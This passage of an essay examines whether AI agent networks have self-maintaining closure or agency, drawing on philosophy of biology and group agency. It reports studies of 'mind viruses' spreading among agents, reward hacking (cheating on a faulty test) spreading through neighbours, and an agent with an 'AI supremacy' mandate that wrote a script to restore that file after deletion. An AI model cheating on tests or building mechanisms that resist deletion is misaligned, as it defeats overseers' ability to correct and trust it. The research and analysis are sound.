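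Adding a short warning about mind viruses to the identity file stopped nearly all spread, and some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to delete the idea. Agents with work to do spread ideas less than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted them. Some models were nearly or completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for real cases on Moltbook and found several attempts, but none was very successful.

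Habits can spread among agents without instructions to pass them on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

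This habit was less durable than a mind virus. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that received only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time. The habit seems to have depended mostly on the earlier conversation remaining in context, and little of it got into the notes.

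Spreading looks like a kind of life and has a circular form. A message leads an agent to write a file, and the file leads the agent to send another message. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) calls this kind of circle a closure of processes and notes that candles and the water cycle also have it, without necessarily having closure of constraints.

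Spreading means making more copies, while closure requires different parts that keep one another in repair. A thing can have either without the other. A mule can't reproduce, but its heart and lungs maintain each other as well as a horse's do. A flu virus has no ribosomes of its own, but it makes thousands of copies of itself using those of the cell it infects. A mind virus similarly relies on a model, a harness and an identity file that already existed, and it does nothing to keep them working.

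A whole network could still resemble a flame. If agents kept dropping an idea and picking it up again from others, the idea would persist only because it kept spreading, as a grass fire lasts by moving on to fresh grass. But every copy would contribute in the same way, like the molecules in an autocatalytic set with only one kind of molecule.

One of Papadopoulos and colleagues' infected agents did more than copy its group's ideology of AI supremacy, which was set out in a "mandate" file. According to its memory file, the agent had created a "self-healing" script that monitored the mandate and a start-up file. If the script restores the mandate when it is deleted, and the mandate leads agents to rewrite the script when that is deleted, then two different parts maintain each other. This would be a small case of closure in a group of agents, and it would depend on the repairs, regardless of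 how far the ideology had spread. One could test for it by wiping the agents' contexts, deleting each file in turn, and checking whether it came back.

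## Whether self-maintenance makes a system an agent

Closure concerns how a system's parts get produced and repaired, so a system can have it without trying to do anything. A patient under general anaesthetic isn't trying to survive, yet has closure because the heart, lungs and kidneys go on maintaining one another. Likewise, even if the "mandate" file and the "self-healing" script really do restore each other, it doesn't follow that something on that computer is trying to survive.

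Calling a system an "AI agent" doesn't settle the question either. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions of this kind use words like "perceiving" and "acting" without explaining them.

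### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description that they expect to be uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from it, each necessary and together sufficient:

1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. **Asymmetry.** The system is an active source of its interaction with those surroundings.
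3. **Normativity.** The system regulates the interaction by norms of its own.

A gas in a container isn't an individual, because the container sets its limits. A desk, lamp and computer make up one "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. If every individual needed an observer to set its limits, that observer would need another, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore set their own limits, as organisms do by continually rebuilding themselves and their boundaries.

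Asymmetry is harder to define. An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings can be hard to use, because the relevant change may be very brief. A person who dives off a cliff moves through the air in much the same way as a person who falls, and they differ only in the split second when they leave the edge.

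Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry as modulation. At certain times, the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions that determine how they interact. The first two equations treat S and E alike. In the third, the system's state changes one of these conditions, p, during some period T. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground. A few muscle movements end that interaction, and for the next few seconds gravity and air resistance determine nearly all of the diver's motion.

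Agency also requires norms, as the tremors of Parkinson's disease show. The person is an individual and the source of the movements, but no norm of that person's governs the tremors. Norms also make failure possible, which is why a bacterium can fail to reach food but a planet can't fail to follow its orbit.

A system can also benefit from an interaction without being the agent in it. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays within the limits it needs to live, but the mother does the warming.

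### Testing a flame, a hurricane and a bacterium

One of the cases in *Defining Agency* is a bacterium that swims towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism, and it meets all three conditions. The paper doesn't test flames or hurricanes, but a reasonable application gives these results:

| System | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Acts by its own norms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
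| Candle flame | Partly; it sustains itself, but the wick fixes its place | Partly; it draws in air, always in the same way | No |
| Hurricane | Mostly; its circulation holds it together | Partly; its wind increases the heat it takes up | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flame comes surprisingly close to qualifying as an agent. In the full definition, an individual is a network of processes in which each depends on another, enables another, and would die out alone. Burning, vaporising and convection fit this fairly well, because the definition concerns processes and doesn't require closure of constraints. The system must also modulate its exchange with its surroundings in a way that helps maintain it. Convection does help maintain the flame, but it is less clear whether it counts as modulation or is just hot gas affecting the air. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this distinction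 often depends on the modeller's choice.

Bickhard's criterion of recursive self-maintenance excludes the flame more clearly. A system meets it if it maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change. A bacterium does this by swimming on while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbling when it is heading towards less, which points it in a new and possibly better direction. A candle flame doesn't meet the criterion because it can't switch to another way of maintaining itself when it is running out of wax.

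(Many modern wicks do correct the flame a little. They curl over as they burn, so the tip burns away and the flame doesn't grow tall and smoky. But this correction comes from the way the manufacturer braided the cotton.)

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, distinguish having a norm from following it. They simulated a minimal metabolism connected to a mechanism that climbs chemical gradients. The metabolism can last in some conditions, but in others, which they call precarious, it tends to die unless its surroundings change. The change that would return it to conditions where it can last sets the norm for its behaviour, and the system follows that norm when the effects of its behaviour correlate positively with that change.

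A hurricane over cool water is also at risk of dying out, and warmer water would sustain it, but it does nothing to reach that water. Large-scale winds mostly determine its path, and they will carry it over cold water or land as readily as over a warm sea.

A correlation between a system's movement and its needs is, on its own, a weak test of whether the system follows norms. The spots in the Gray–Scott model move towards the food they need, although they have no closure and no steering mechanism. Anyone who doesn't want to count the spots as following norms needs a stricter test.

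### The argument from organisation, premise by premise

Philosophers in the organisational tradition do ask for more. Their case for linking agency to closure has four premises:

1. An agent acts by norms of its own.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it has a stake in its own existence.
3. Only a system with closure has a full stake in its own existence.
4. An agent also regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms.

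If all four claims are true, an agent needs both closure and regulation. In that case, a flame has neither, and the anaesthetised patient has closure but is temporarily not acting as a person.

Barandiaran and Egbert use the example of a coffee machine to support the premise that an agent must have norms of its own. Whether the machine is broken depends on what its designer or user wants, and the same machine can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. One can object that people also get many of their norms from elsewhere, so if a clerk who follows the firm's rules is acting, a program that follows its designer's rules should count as acting too.

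Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a norm can start outside an individual, provided that the individual adopts it and is affected by success or failure. A clerk who keeps failing may lose the job, while a simple program is in the same state after a failure as before it. This argument counts against calling a coffee machine an agent, but it is less decisive against the OpenLife agents, which could rewrite the files that guided them and would stop if their money ran out. If the outside origin of a norm doesn't rule out the clerk as an agent, it can't by itself rule out the OpenLife agents.

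The main rival theory bases norms on natural selection. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, a kidney is supposed to filter blood because ancestral kidneys were selected for doing so. A system could then have norms unrelated to its own survival. Training also selects among possible behaviours, so a defender of this theory could say that a language model ought to produce whatever its training rewarded, even if nothing is at stake for the model.

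Bickhard replies with Millikan's own thought experiment, in which a lion comes into existence by chance as a molecule-for-molecule copy of one in a zoo. On the selection theory, the new lion's kidneys have no function, although they filter its blood just as well. So having a function makes no difference to what happens in the lion. Bickhard adds that a trait has to be useful before selection can favour it, so the theory presupposes the usefulness it should explain. This is a good reason to think that current organisation explains how a kidney helps a lion. But a follower of Millikan can accept that and still deny that being useful is the same as being *supposed* to do something.

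Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue in *Living Systems* that the circular organisation of living things can't justify attributing purposes to them, because two schools share the same account of that organisation but disagree about purposes. Enactivists, who see cognition as growing out of an organism's activity in its world, conclude that organisms have purposes and values. The autopoietic school of Humberto Maturana concludes that organisms have no more purposes than rivers or lightning.

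Enactivists also argue that people know from their own experience what it is like to have goals, and that other organisms are living beings too. This gives some support for attributing goals to other animals, but much less for attributing them to a bacterium and almost none for attributing them to a memory file. The second premise therefore remains open to doubt in the cases that matter most here.

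**Closure and a full stake.** The best argument for requiring closure is that it allows a part to fail while the system survives. An animal can live with one kidney working badly, even though its other organs depend on that kidney to work well. A flame also ceases to exist if its activity fails, and the 2009 account gave norms even to flames, but a flame has no separate part that could malfunction.

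This makes closure important for norms about parts, but it does less to show that the whole flame has no stake, because a flame short of air can burn badly for a while and then recover. The word "full" hides this difficulty, and the third premise is probably the weakest of the four.

García-Valdecasas argues that self-production isn't enough for purpose. Autocatalysis, in which molecules speed up their own production, has the defining features of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term for self-production, but it isn't directed at any purpose. The ring of three catalysts raises the same problem for closure. A defender can reply that the premise makes closure necessary for a full stake, but not sufficient. Then something else must also be needed to give a system a stake, and the premise doesn't specify what that is.

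Several theorists agree that agency requires more than closure. Mossio describes an agent as a system whose organisation makes its behaviour possible and whose behaviour helps maintain that organisation. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) requires both closure and an internal goal, and finds the two together only in organisms so far.

The bacterium, however, is an awkward example. In the 1960s the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use and ignores some that it uses well. Its receptors respond to a molecule's shape, whether or not the molecule helps the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues recognise the general problem. They require regulation to involve the whole system, and they ask how to treat reflexes, which are useful even though they work independently of the rest of the organism.

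One reply is that *E. coli* builds and repairs its receptors, and that following their signals usually brings it food. It also has a receptor that responds to the state of its energy supply, which connects its swimming more closely to its metabolism. A reading of the premise that still excluded *E. coli* would be too strict for a theory that takes bacteria as its model.

### Closure as the ground of agency

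*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the step from closure to agency longer. It distinguishes four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints it needs, which amounts to closure |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to keep or recover the states in which it can survive |
| Agency | Adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen |
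| Open-endedness | Changes which actions and differences in its surroundings matter to it |

On this view, agency depends on closure, but the system must also produce and maintain the organisation it uses to anticipate future conditions. A thermostat doesn't qualify because its designer chose the sensor, the heater and the target temperature. Laboratory vesicles that grow and reproduce don't qualify either, unless someone shows that some of their internal states prepare them for future conditions.

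The paper allows that a nonliving machine could meet the four conditions, and it doesn't present them as stages that every system passes through. It criticises *Defining Agency* for equating agency with adaptive self-stabilisation, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also settle into stable behaviour. This criticism is a little unfair, since Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems whose norms come only from outside. But a standard based on anticipation would exclude the flame without relying on what a modeller chooses to count as modulation.

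*A Matter of Time* argues that current AI systems can become very skilled without their own survival being at stake. OpenLife is a partial exception because its agents could plan their spending, and spending badly could stop them.

### Agency without self-maintenance

All of this depends on the first premise, that an agent acts by its own norms, but two influential accounts of agency do not rely on that premise.

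The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win, knows the position and will choose a good move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. He argues that if it predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, regardless of where its goals came from or who repairs it.

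A system isn't an agent just because one can attribute beliefs and desires to it. One could say that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but anybody could predict that without mentioning beliefs. Saying that a candle flame wants to keep burning leads to a false prediction, that it will burn more slowly when the wax runs low.

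Barandiaran and colleagues regard behaviour as weaker evidence than the mechanism that produces it. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux shows why. An observer who saw only the messages might predict the next one by assuming that both agents enjoyed talking. Someone who knew about the standing instruction to reply could predict it just as well without that assumption.

Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a related account to groups in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A simple robot that finds fallen objects and stands them up can qualify, and so can a group that has a procedure for forming consistent views and acting on them.

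A simple majority vote isn't always such a procedure. Suppose three agents must decide whether to release a program, and all agree to release it only if it is both fast and safe:

| Member | Is it fast? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but separate majorities hold that the program is fast, that it is safe, and that it should not be released. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always avoid such inconsistencies if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike. The group can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on speed and safety and letting those answers determine whether to release the program, but it will then release a program that two of its three members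 would have held back. List and Pettit take cases like this to show that a group's view can be more than a summary of its members' views.

By this standard, the team of 1,000 AI agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem may well have been a group agent. Its database represented what the team had proved, its goal was to prove the theorem, and the lead assigned work based on both. The proof checker rejected faulty steps, which helped keep the team's results consistent. None of this required the team to maintain itself, and it didn't matter that a person had set the goal or that the team ended when its task did.

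The team might instead have been one agent, the lead, with 999 tools. One could test this by replacing the lead halfway through. If the records and procedures kept the work on course, that would be evidence that the team itself was an agent.

Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* takes almost the opposite view of what groups need, arguing that the enactive approach can establish autonomous agency for groups and for systems that combine people and machines, while accounts based on intentions cannot. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues are useful here because being alive is not one of them.

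Dennett's account and List and Pettit's are both reasonable to use for predicting a swarm or coordinating with it. The first premise becomes important when someone asks whether anything matters to the swarm itself, which can't be determined from successful prediction.

### What depends on the answer

Saying that a system wants to continue is a useful explanation if it predicts something that a simpler explanation doesn't. If Ash and Flux wanted to keep talking, they should look for another channel when someone blocks Discord, whereas if they were only following the instruction to reply, they should stop once no messages arrive.

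In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami doubt that self-maintenance can explain agency even in organisms, as long as theorists identify purposes with constraints. If constraints in a person's brain and body are enough to make them climb a hill, their wish to reach the top seems to play no part in causing the climb. Froese and colleagues require that behaviour with a purpose be measurably different from behaviour without one. They suggest that purposes show up as extra unpredictability in the body's processes, though they call this idea speculative.

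A simpler answer is that we can predict from Sid's wish that Sid will take another path if the first is blocked, even though this means using different muscles. The constraints produce each movement, and we use the wish to describe what the different movements have in common. The same reasoning could apply to a program that reached the same result by routes nobody had specified.

Engineers can end a self-sustaining overload just by limiting the load, because nothing in the overload replaces the clients they cut off. A system that compensates is harder to stop, since an operator also has to consider the alternatives it might use.

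*A Matter of Time* proposes a way to test for compensation that relies on anticipation. It has two parts, a gain in prediction and the effect of an intervention:

G_pred = L₀ − L₁

L₀ is the error in predicting whether the system will stay viable, based on its present surroundings and reactions. L₁ is the error when the prediction also uses internal states that may represent the future. G_int is how much the system's ability to keep itself viable declines when a researcher disrupts those states, compared with a similar disruption elsewhere.

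Suppose a researcher uses a persistent agent's balance and recent spending to predict when it will run out of money, and is wrong by six days on average. Adding the agent's written spending plan reduces the error to four days, so G_pred is two days. The researcher then deletes the plan from one copy of the agent and an unrelated file of the same length from another. If the copy without the plan runs out of money three days before the other, G_int is three days. Both results are necessary because a plan could predict the agent's spending without influencing it, and deleting a file could change spending even if the file had nothing to do with the future.

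When *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it can't use, it fails to get food and its upkeep suffers. If the second premise is right, the bacterium has made an error by its own standard. A malformed plan from LiteRAG's planner is an error by the programmers' standard, and it doesn't harm the planner.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria it uses are its own. They answer no to both for language models, which they say can't judge their outputs without an outside signal. That is too simple for present-day agents, which often test their own code or run a proof checker and then fix what fails. People made those tools, but the agent decides when to use them and what to do about the result. Rafiee and Sutton's answer about the criteria is better supported, because people usually decide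 what the code should do.

The OpenLife agent sami is a more interesting case because its costly wake-ups shortened the time it could run, and its files contained instructions to care about how long it could run. However, the researchers both chose the interval between wake-ups and corrected it.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency machines appear to have belongs to the people who made them. They attribute any harm AI may do entirely to its designers and users. They also think it would be hard to say whether the machine or its creator should judge if the machine's actions succeeded.

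Their conclusion about harm doesn't depend on their view of agency. A cholera bacterium meets the three conditions for an agent, but nobody holds it responsible for an epidemic. A court can hold a company liable even though it has no metabolism. List and Pettit hold a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes, and they don't require the group to maintain itself.

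They also hold that a group's responsibility doesn't cancel the responsibility of the individuals who designed it or acted for it. If a swarm deleted a hospital's records, its owners couldn't excuse themselves by proving that the swarm was an agent. A court would still ask who gave the swarm access to the records, what instructions it had, and whether anyone could have stopped it.
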